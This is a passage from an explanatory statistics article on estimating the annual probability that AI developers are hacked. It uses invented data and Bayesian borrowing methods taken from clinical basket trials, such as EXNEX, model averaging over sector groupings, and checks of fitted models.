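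*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) measures firm size by market value. It covers 4,950 listed firms, 400 of which suffered a total of 735 data breaches between 2006 and 2015. For firms worth between about $100 million and $100 billion, breach frequency rose roughly as market value to the power 0.6, so a firm worth ten times as much would have about four times as many breaches.

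They also compared 12 sectors, but warned that sector was "likely confounded with firm size" and that they had too little data to analyze the two together. The invented data could have the same problem. Technology firms have 2.5 times the chipmakers' rate, and under the 0.6 power law, size alone would explain this if the technology firms were worth 4.6 times as much as the chipmakers. An analyst who knew each firm's size could include both size and sector in the model, but could not separate their effects if nearly all the large firms were technology firms.

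The choice of size measure matters most for a company with few employees and a very high valuation. In an invented example, an AI developer has 2,000 employees and is worth $100 billion, while most firms with that many employees are worth about $5 billion. Under the power law, firms worth $100 billion have six times the intrusion rate of firms worth $5 billion. If the rate for $5 billion firms is 0.03 per firm-year, the developer's estimated rate is 0.03 when size is measured by employees and 0.18 when it is measured by valuation.

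The estimated annual probability is 3.9% with the lower of these two rates as the prior mean and 10.4% with the higher. Both estimates give the prior a weight of 18 firm-years and combine it with the AI developers' record of one compromise in 20 firm-years. This range is wider than the one from choosing between sectors.

Staff size matters because a small staff offers intruders fewer ways in, and market value matters because a high valuation often reflects valuable secrets, which should attract more attempts. Wheatley and colleagues used market value to stand for both, which works if the two rise together, as they do in most firms but not in a company like the invented developer. If half of the size effect came from staff and half from value, the developer's expected rate would be about 2.5 times that of other firms with 2,000 employees. Ordinary firms provide little evidence about how to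 divide the effect, so any estimate for such a company is an extrapolation.

The power law describes breaches of personal data, and a state that wants model weights may respond to a firm's value differently from a criminal who wants customer records. An analyst should also avoid pairing an AI developer's 2023 record with its much higher 2026 valuation. Wheatley and colleagues used each breached firm's value on the day before the breach.

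### Firms that belong to several groups

Google and Meta are both large technology firms and AI developers. SpaceX, which absorbed the AI developer xAI in 2026, is also a defense contractor, so it could belong to three of the four groups. If an analyst puts such a firm in every group that fits, the model counts its compromises and firm-years more than once.

Suppose that two of the invented AI developers are also among the technology firms, and that together they account for eight firm-years and the AI developers' only compromise. Adding the two groups counts these firms twice, which gives 16 compromises in 120 firm-years instead of the correct 15 in 112. The next table compares different ways of counting them, using all three comparison sectors and the weaker prior.

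| Where the two firms count (invented data) | AI developers' record | Technology firms' record | AI developers' annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both groups | 1 in 20 | 15 in 100 | 7.4% |
| Only as AI developers | 1 in 20 | 14 in 92 | 7.5% |
| Only as technology firms | 0 in 12 | 15 in 100 | 6.3% |

Double counting hardly changes the estimate here, because the overlap is small. Removing the two firms from the AI developers changes it more, because that also removes the group's only compromise. With a larger overlap, double counting would make the intervals too narrow, because the model would treat duplicate records as new evidence. It would also make the two groups' rates look more alike than they are. The analyst would then underestimate the spread between sectors and move the AI developers' estimate too far toward the average.

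An analyst who has only each group's totals may not be able to tell how much the groups overlap. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Zeckhauser, 1971) shows how to handle overlapping summaries of normally distributed data when the exact overlap is known. For hacking records, the easiest way to find the overlap is to keep a list of firms, with one row for each firm and year.

Such a list also makes it possible to use a multiple-membership model, in which each firm appears once but can belong to several sectors. *Hierarchical Models* notes that hierarchical models can handle overlapping groups as well as nested ones. The firm's log rate becomes:

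log rate = common mean + w₁ × (effect of sector 1) + w₂ × (effect of sector 2) + … + firm effect

The weights w add up to 1 for each firm. A company that is half technology firm and half AI developer gets half of each sector's effect, and its record affects the estimates for both sectors. Its expected rate is 0.106, the geometric mean of the partially pooled rates calculated earlier for technology firms (0.144) and AI developers (0.078). The weights could come from each business's share of staff or revenue, and they can change from year to year. For example, xAI's record before the merger would count entirely toward the AI developers, while SpaceX's record afterwards would be split among sectors.

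However, averaging the sector effects may well give too low a rate. A state that wants rocket technology and another that wants model weights could both attack SpaceX, and an intruder who got in through either business would have compromised the company. Its rate could then be closer to the sum of the sectors' rates than to their average. With equal weights on defense contractors, technology firms and AI developers, the model gives a rate of 0.11 a year, or an annual probability of 10%. Adding the three rates gives 0.34, or 29%. The sum is probably too high, because some attempts would target the company whatever its business. An analyst could allow for the added risk of belonging to several sectors by including a covariate for the number of sectors.

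### Choosing the grouping before seeing the answer

An analyst who tries all seven groupings with both priors gets 14 estimates of the annual probability, ranging from 5.3% to 12.3%. An insurer who wanted to justify a high premium could pick technology firms, a developer who wanted a low premium could pick chipmakers, and either could give a plausible reason for the choice afterwards.

Even an honest analyst can be misled by choosing the grouping after seeing the data. Suppose three sectors each have 100 firm-years of data and the same true rate of 0.11. By chance alone, the highest of their observed rates will average about 0.138 and the lowest about 0.082. With the stronger prior, the estimated annual probability for AI developers would be 11.5% using the sector with the highest observed rate and 7.3% using the one with the lowest.

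The problem resembles running many tests and publishing only one. A 1997 American Statistical Association guideline, quoted in a University of Texas guide to statistical mistakes, warns that selecting the one significant result from many "poses a grave risk of an incorrect conclusion". It also calls failing to disclose the other tests highly misleading.

The remedy is to write down the main grouping, the reasons for it and the alternatives before collecting the counts. If the analyst has already seen the counts, as will often happen with well-known incidents, they should say so when reporting the results. For the invented data, pooling all three sectors would be a sensible main grouping, because no single sector is clearly the best match and a single sector can't show how much sectors differ.

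The analyst should then report the results for every grouping on the list and the uncertainty within each. Under the weaker prior, the main estimate is 7.4%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 17%. Comparing AI developers with one sector at a time gives estimates from 5.3% to 9.2%. The interval is 0.7% to 14% when they are compared with chipmakers and 2.4% to 20% when they are compared with technology firms.

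The range from 5.3% to 9.2% shows only how much the estimate depends on the choice of sector, so it is not a 95% interval. To turn it into a statement of probability, an analyst would have to judge how plausible each grouping is, and can make that judgment explicit by averaging over the groupings.

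## How can a model allow for doubt about whether AI developers belong?

An analyst who doubts that the AI developers' compromise rate comes from the same distribution as the other groups' rates can add a second possibility to the model, that their rate is unrelated to the others, and give each a probability. With a prior worth 92 firm-years, this lowers the invented AI developers' estimated annual probability of compromise from 9.4% to 8.6% and makes the estimate much less certain. But one compromise in 20 firm-years is weak evidence about which possibility is right, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting probabilities.

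### A mixture of two priors

The best-known model of this kind is EXNEX, short for "exchangeable–nonexchangeable". *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata* (Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it for basket trials, which test one cancer drug on several types of tumor that share a genetic mutation. Each tumor type may have only a dozen patients, so researchers want to borrow information across types. However, the drug may fail against one type but work against the rest.

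The hacking problem has the same structure as the drug trials. Both have a few groups, some with very little data, and a plausible reason to expect the groups to be similar, though one may be different. The main change is that the hacking model must estimate a rate per firm-year instead of the share of patients who respond to a drug. The hacking data are also worse, because firms don't find every intruder, whereas doctors examine every patient in a trial.

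For a group with rate λ, the model is:

with probability w: log λ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

with probability 1 − w: log λ ~ Normal(m, s²)

The first line is the usual hierarchical model, with a common mean μ and between-sector spread τ. In the second line, the analyst fixes m and s in advance and makes s large, so a group's estimate depends almost entirely on its own record. Each group can have its own weight w. The example below applies the mixture only to AI developers.

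Gamma distributions make the calculation possible by hand. Let the common distribution have settings a = 1.98 and b = 18, as in the first partial pooling calculation, and let the separate prior have settings 0.5 and 1. The separate prior has a mean of 0.5 compromises per firm-year but counts as only one firm-year of data. Under a gamma prior, the probability of exactly one compromise in E firm-years is:

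a × [b/(b + E)]^a × E/(b + E)

For 20 firm-years, this is 0.237 under the common distribution and 0.104 under the separate prior. Bayes' rule then updates the weight. Starting from w = 0.5, the new weight is

(0.5 × 0.237)/(0.5 × 0.237 + 0.5 × 0.104) = 0.70

The separate prior alone would give the AI developers an annual probability of 6.7%. Averaging this with the partially pooled estimate of 7.4%, using weights of 0.30 and 0.70, gives 7.2%.

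The stronger prior, worth 92 firm-years, also gives a weight of 0.70. The estimate is 8.6%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 16%, compared with 5% to 15% under ordinary partial pooling. Most of the added uncertainty is at the lower end, because AI developers' rate could be much lower than the other groups' rates if it is unrelated to them.

These calculations treat the common distribution as known, but software can estimate it along with the weights. Boehringer Ingelheim's *Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Basket Trials* (2026) is a free package that fits both EXNEX and the ordinary hierarchical model. It handles yes-or-no outcomes, so an analyst with counts of compromises would have to write the model in more general software.

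### Why the starting weight is mostly a judgment

The table shows how the results depend on the starting weight.

| Starting weight w (invented data) | Weight after the data | Annual probability, prior worth 18 firm-years | Annual probability, prior worth 92 firm-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36–0.37 | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.4% | 9.2% |

A skeptic who starts with a weight of 0.2 on AI developers belonging with the other firms still thinks they probably don't after seeing the data, and someone who starts at 0.8 becomes even more confident that they do. Under the weaker prior, 20 firm-years of data could raise the weight from 0.5 to at most 0.72, however many compromises occurred. With no compromises, it would rise only to 0.51.

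More compromises would lower the weight much further, to 0.47 with six and 0.14 with ten. With ten, the mixture would put the annual probability at 37%, compared with 27% under ordinary partial pooling. The mixture therefore protects against error when a group is obviously at higher risk than the rest, but not when it is only moderately different.

The separate prior has to be wide, but making it as wide as possible is a mistake. If its mean were 5 compromises per firm-year instead of 0.5, with the first setting still at 0.5, the weight would rise to 0.87. A prior that allows for such high rates gives less probability to every realistic count, which shifts weight to the common distribution. With a mean of 0.1, the weight would be only 0.57.

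*How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2024) repeats the original advice on choosing the separate prior. The analyst centers the prior on a plausible guess ρ for the response rate and gives the rate's log odds a variance of 1/ρ + 1/(1 − ρ), roughly the uncertainty left after observing one patient. The separate prior for AI developers follows the same idea, with one firm-year in place of one patient.

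Putting a prior on w instead of fixing it does not solve the problem. Daniells and colleagues cite a proof that only the mean of such a prior affects the results, so an analyst who considers every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely gets the same estimate as one who fixes w at 0.5.

Evidence about w has to come from similar cases. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* estimates the weight from several drugs that researchers had tested in the same two populations. *Bridging across patient subgroups in phase I oncology trials* suggests asking experts or using the final weights from earlier patient groups. For AI developers, the similar cases would be other industries that were once new, such as cloud computing. If most of them were hacked about as often as older industries, w should be high, but nobody appears to have collected the data to check this.

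### Averaging over every way of grouping the sectors

EXNEX allows only two possibilities for each group, but AI developers might resemble chipmakers and not defense contractors. Another method considers every way of dividing the groups into clusters with equal rates. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (Schmitt and Baumann, 2024) illustrates this method with three groups, which can be divided in five ways. Four groups can be divided in 15 ways.

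The analyst gives each of the 15 divisions a starting probability. For each division, they add up the records within each cluster, as in complete pooling, and calculate how probable the four groups' counts would be if that division were correct. They multiply this by the starting probability, then rescale the results to add up to 100%, which gives each division's final probability. The estimate for AI developers is the average of the estimates from all 15 divisions, weighted by these final probabilities.

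The following table applies this to the invented data, with equal starting probabilities and the wide prior (settings 0.5 and 1) for each cluster's rate.

| How the four groups divide (invented data) | Number of ways | Starting probability | Probability after the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 1 | 7% | 18% |
| Three together, one alone | 4 | 27% | 31% |
| Two pairs | 3 | 20% | 30% |
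| One pair, two alone | 6 | 40% | 21% |
| All four separate | 1 | 7% | 1% |

AI developers are alone in five of the 15 divisions, and the total probability of those five falls from 33% to 20%. AI developers' average annual probability of compromise is 8.7%.

As with EXNEX, the starting probabilities affect the answer. In the best-performing versions in Schmitt and Baumann's study, each additional distinct rate reduced a division's starting probability by a factor of 7.4, which favors pooling and would give 9.8% here. In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) made the starting probability proportional to the square of the number of distinct rates, which favors separate rates and would give 8.2%.

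Some analysts keep only the most probable division. Daletzakis, van den Bor and colleagues (2025) describe one such method, which borrows only within the chosen clusters, in *Response Rate Estimation in Single-Stage Basket Trials*. In the invented data, the most probable division pairs defense contractors with technology firms and chipmakers with AI developers, which would lower the AI developers' estimate to 6.0%. But that division has a probability of only 24%, so with this little data it is safer to average over all the divisions.

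### Asking about one sector at a time

Alexander Kaizer and colleagues developed the multisource exchangeability model, which starts from the group of interest, here AI developers. Each other sector either has the same rate as AI developers or has its own, so three other sectors give eight (2 × 2 × 2) combinations. The analyst weights each combination by how well it explains the counts, then averages the resulting estimates. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, a 2026 review, classes this as a form of model averaging and describes such methods as particularly attractive when exchangeability is uncertain.

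With equal starting probabilities and the same wide prior, the eight combinations give AI developers an average annual probability of 10.3%, higher than the 8.7% from the 15 divisions. The probability of sharing the AI developers' rate is 79% for defense contractors, 71% for technology firms and 60% for chipmakers. This order is strange because the chipmakers' recorded rate of 0.06 is by far the closest to the AI developers' 0.05.

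This happens because defense contractors and technology firms resemble each other. The eight-combination model gives every excluded sector its own rate, so those two can share a rate only if AI developers share it too. The 15 divisions include some that pair the two without AI developers, and with all 15 allowed, chipmakers are the most likely match for AI developers, at 55%. An analyst who uses the eight-combination model should check whether similarity among the other sectors produced the result.

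A version by Hobbs and Landin (2018) considers every pair of groups instead. Four groups have six pairs, and each pair is either exchangeable or not, so there are 64 combinations. Some combinations are hard to interpret as equal rates. For example, AI developers may match chipmakers, and chipmakers may match defense contractors, but AI developers may not match defense contractors.

### Heavy tails and covariates

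A simpler way to allow for an unusual group is to replace the normal distribution of sector effects with one that makes extreme values more likely, such as Student's t, much as Pericchi and Perez did for the baseball players. If τ is 0.31, a normal distribution gives a 0.3% chance that a sector's rate is less than 0.4 times or more than 2.5 times the typical rate. A t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same scale gives a 4% chance. As with EXNEX, the change would make little difference to the estimate for a group with one compromise, because one compromise is too few to tell whether the group's rate is extreme.

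Covariates are more useful when the analyst knows why a group might differ. *Bayesian Methods Incorporating Baseline Covariates for Borrowing Historical Control Data* describes a method for clinical trials that combines covariates with model averaging. It first gives more weight to patients from earlier trials whose characteristics match those of the new patients, then averages over models that do and don't treat the two sources as exchangeable. An analyst could give more weight to chipmakers and technology firms that are similar in size and age to the AI developers.

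AI developers may also belong with the other groups in one respect but not another. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (Cao, Mozgunov and Zheng, 2025) extended EXNEX to a drug's benefits and side effects, with separate probabilities that both, either or neither are exchangeable. The same structure could describe state and criminal intrusions, since criminals may treat AI developers like any other technology firm even if foreign intelligence services do not.

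### What simulated trials show

Researchers can test these methods on simulated trials, where they know the true response rates. The main risk of borrowing is a false positive, which means concluding that the drug works against a tumor type when it has no worthwhile effect on it.

In *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials*, Jin, Riviere and colleagues (2020) simulated six tumor types with up to 24 patients each. The response rate was 40% where the drug worked and 20% where it didn't. They set each method's threshold so that false positives would occur 10% of the time if the drug worked on none of the six.

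| Method | Effect found, five types respond | False positives for the sixth | Effect found, only one type responds | False positives for the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate analysis | 82% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| EXNEX | 94% | 34% | 79% | 14% |
| Ordinary hierarchical model | 97% | 63% | 71% | 19% |

When five of the six types responded, the ordinary hierarchical model wrongly found a response in the sixth more than half the time. EXNEX made this error about half as often, but still three times as often as analyzing each type separately. When only one type responded, both forms of borrowing made its response harder to detect. Jin and colleagues also proposed a model that borrows more between types with similar results. It had a 26% false positive rate for the type that differed from the others and detected 91% of the real effects.

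Daniells and colleagues (2023) simulated trials with five groups of 13 patients. False positives reached 42% under the ordinary hierarchical model and 16% under EXNEX. The paper attributes EXNEX's false positives to its fixed starting weight of 0.5, which changes too little in response to the data. When the drug worked on all five groups, borrowing brought a modest gain, with EXNEX detecting the effect 92% of the time and separate analysis 88%. When response rates were chosen at random, EXNEX gave correct results for all five groups in 64% of trials, compared with 58% for separate analysis.

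The simulations by Schmitt and Baumann come closest to the situation of AI developers, a small group beside much larger ones. In one set, five groups had 10, 10, 25, 25 and 30 patients. When every group had a response rate of 35%, EXNEX detected the effect in a ten-patient group 83% of the time. When one ten-patient group had a rate of 40% and the other four groups had 15%, EXNEX detected the effect in that group only 24% of the time. Ten patients provide little evidence under any method, but a method that limited borrowing according to group size detected the effect 39% of the time.

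Under that limit, a small group can borrow no more than its own sample size from a larger group. For the invented AI developers, the limit would be 20 firm-years from each sector, or 60 in total, which is between the 18 and 92 firm-years of the two priors.

These studies mostly concern decisions about whether a drug works, but the aim here is to estimate a rate. Daletzakis and colleagues compared how accurately seven borrowing methods estimated response rates in six groups. The ordinary hierarchical model had the smallest errors when the groups were alike. No method was best overall, though EXNEX was the most consistent. When the groups differed a lot, using each group's own response rate was at least as accurate as borrowing. With 100 patients per group, the choice of method made little difference.

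*A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (Cao, Zheng and Mozgunov, 2026) also simulated four groups. It used an extended EXNEX to find the best of five doses for each group, across 70 scenarios covering every combination of best doses. Borrowing raised the average chance of choosing the right dose from 31% to 38%. The gain was 12 percentage points when all four groups needed the same dose and 5 points when all four needed different ones.

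Borrowing did worse in three of the 70 scenarios. In one, two groups needed the second dose and two needed the fifth, but the model tended to move its choices toward the third and fourth. Similarly, if two of the invented sectors had very low rates and two had very high ones, an estimate near the average could be wrong for all four.

Adding AI developers to a model of older industries is most like adding a new tumor type to a trial already under way. The 2024 paper by Daniells and colleagues found that borrowing information from the existing groups made a real effect in the new group much easier to detect, especially if the drug worked on many of the existing groups. If the new group was different, analyzing it separately controlled false positives better and protected the estimates for the existing groups. An analyst can protect the older sectors' estimates while still borrowing, by using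 the older sectors to estimate the AI developers' rate but leaving AI developers out when estimating the older sectors' rates.

### Checking a fitted model

The analyst can test how well a model predicts a new sector by removing a known sector, predicting its count from the others, and comparing the prediction with the actual count. The next table shows the results for each of the three older sectors in the invented data. Each prediction uses the average rate of the other two sectors and a prior worth 92 firm-years.

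| Sector removed (invented data) | Expected compromises | 95% range | Actual compromises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense contractors | 21 | 8 to 39 | 24 |
| Chipmakers | 13.5 | 5 to 25 | 6 |
| Large technology firms | 9 | 2 to 19 | 15 |

All three counts fall within their ranges, but the ranges are so wide that this is a weak test. Any count from 5 to 25 compromises at chipmakers would have passed.

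A forecast's logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual count, so a higher score is better. The three forecasts' scores sum to −10.2 with a prior worth 92 firm-years, −10.6 with one worth 18, and −11.1 with complete pooling. The three actual counts were therefore about 1.5 times as probable under the stronger prior as under the weaker one, and about 2.5 times as probable as under complete pooling. These differences are too small to choose between the models, and the comparison is biased toward the prior worth 92 firm-years because that value came from the same three sectors.

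The analyst should also check the errors for each sector, because the average error can hide poor predictions for one of them. *Bayesian hierarchical meta‐analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* compared predictions for several classes of cancer treatment. In one analysis, borrowing information across classes left the overall error almost unchanged, but the predictions for one class were worse than when each class was analyzed separately. This was apparently because the model had moved that class's estimates too far toward those of the others.

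The same method can test whether the AI developers' count is surprising. With the stronger prior, data from the other three sectors give a prediction of 2.2 compromises in 20 firm-years, with a 95% range of 0 to 6, so the actual count of one is unsurprising. Seven or more would suggest that AI developers are hacked unusually often. Zero would also be unsurprising, since it has a probability of 14%. The probability of seeing no compromises would fall below 5% only with about 32 firm-years of records, or 64 with the weaker prior.

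Three sectors are enough to reveal a model that fails badly, for example if one sector had 60 compromises where the model allowed for at most 25, but too few to show how often a new sector will differ. Even if all three clearly belonged together, the true share of sectors that belong could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence, because at that share all three would still belong 5% of the time. The starting weight w could therefore reasonably be anything from about 0.4 up, or lower if the analyst chose the three sectors because they seemed alike.

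Removing individual firms would provide many more forecasts to score. This is worth doing because it tests the assumed differences between firms in a sector. However, a model could predict very well how often another defense contractor is hacked and still be wrong about AI developers.

Scoring forecasts for the AI developers themselves would be the most direct test, but it would take even longer than testing whether their rate is double or half the average. If the pooled estimate of 9.4% a year were right, it would take nearly 600 firm-years of data for the results to favor it over the separate estimate of 6.7% by 20 to 1 on average.
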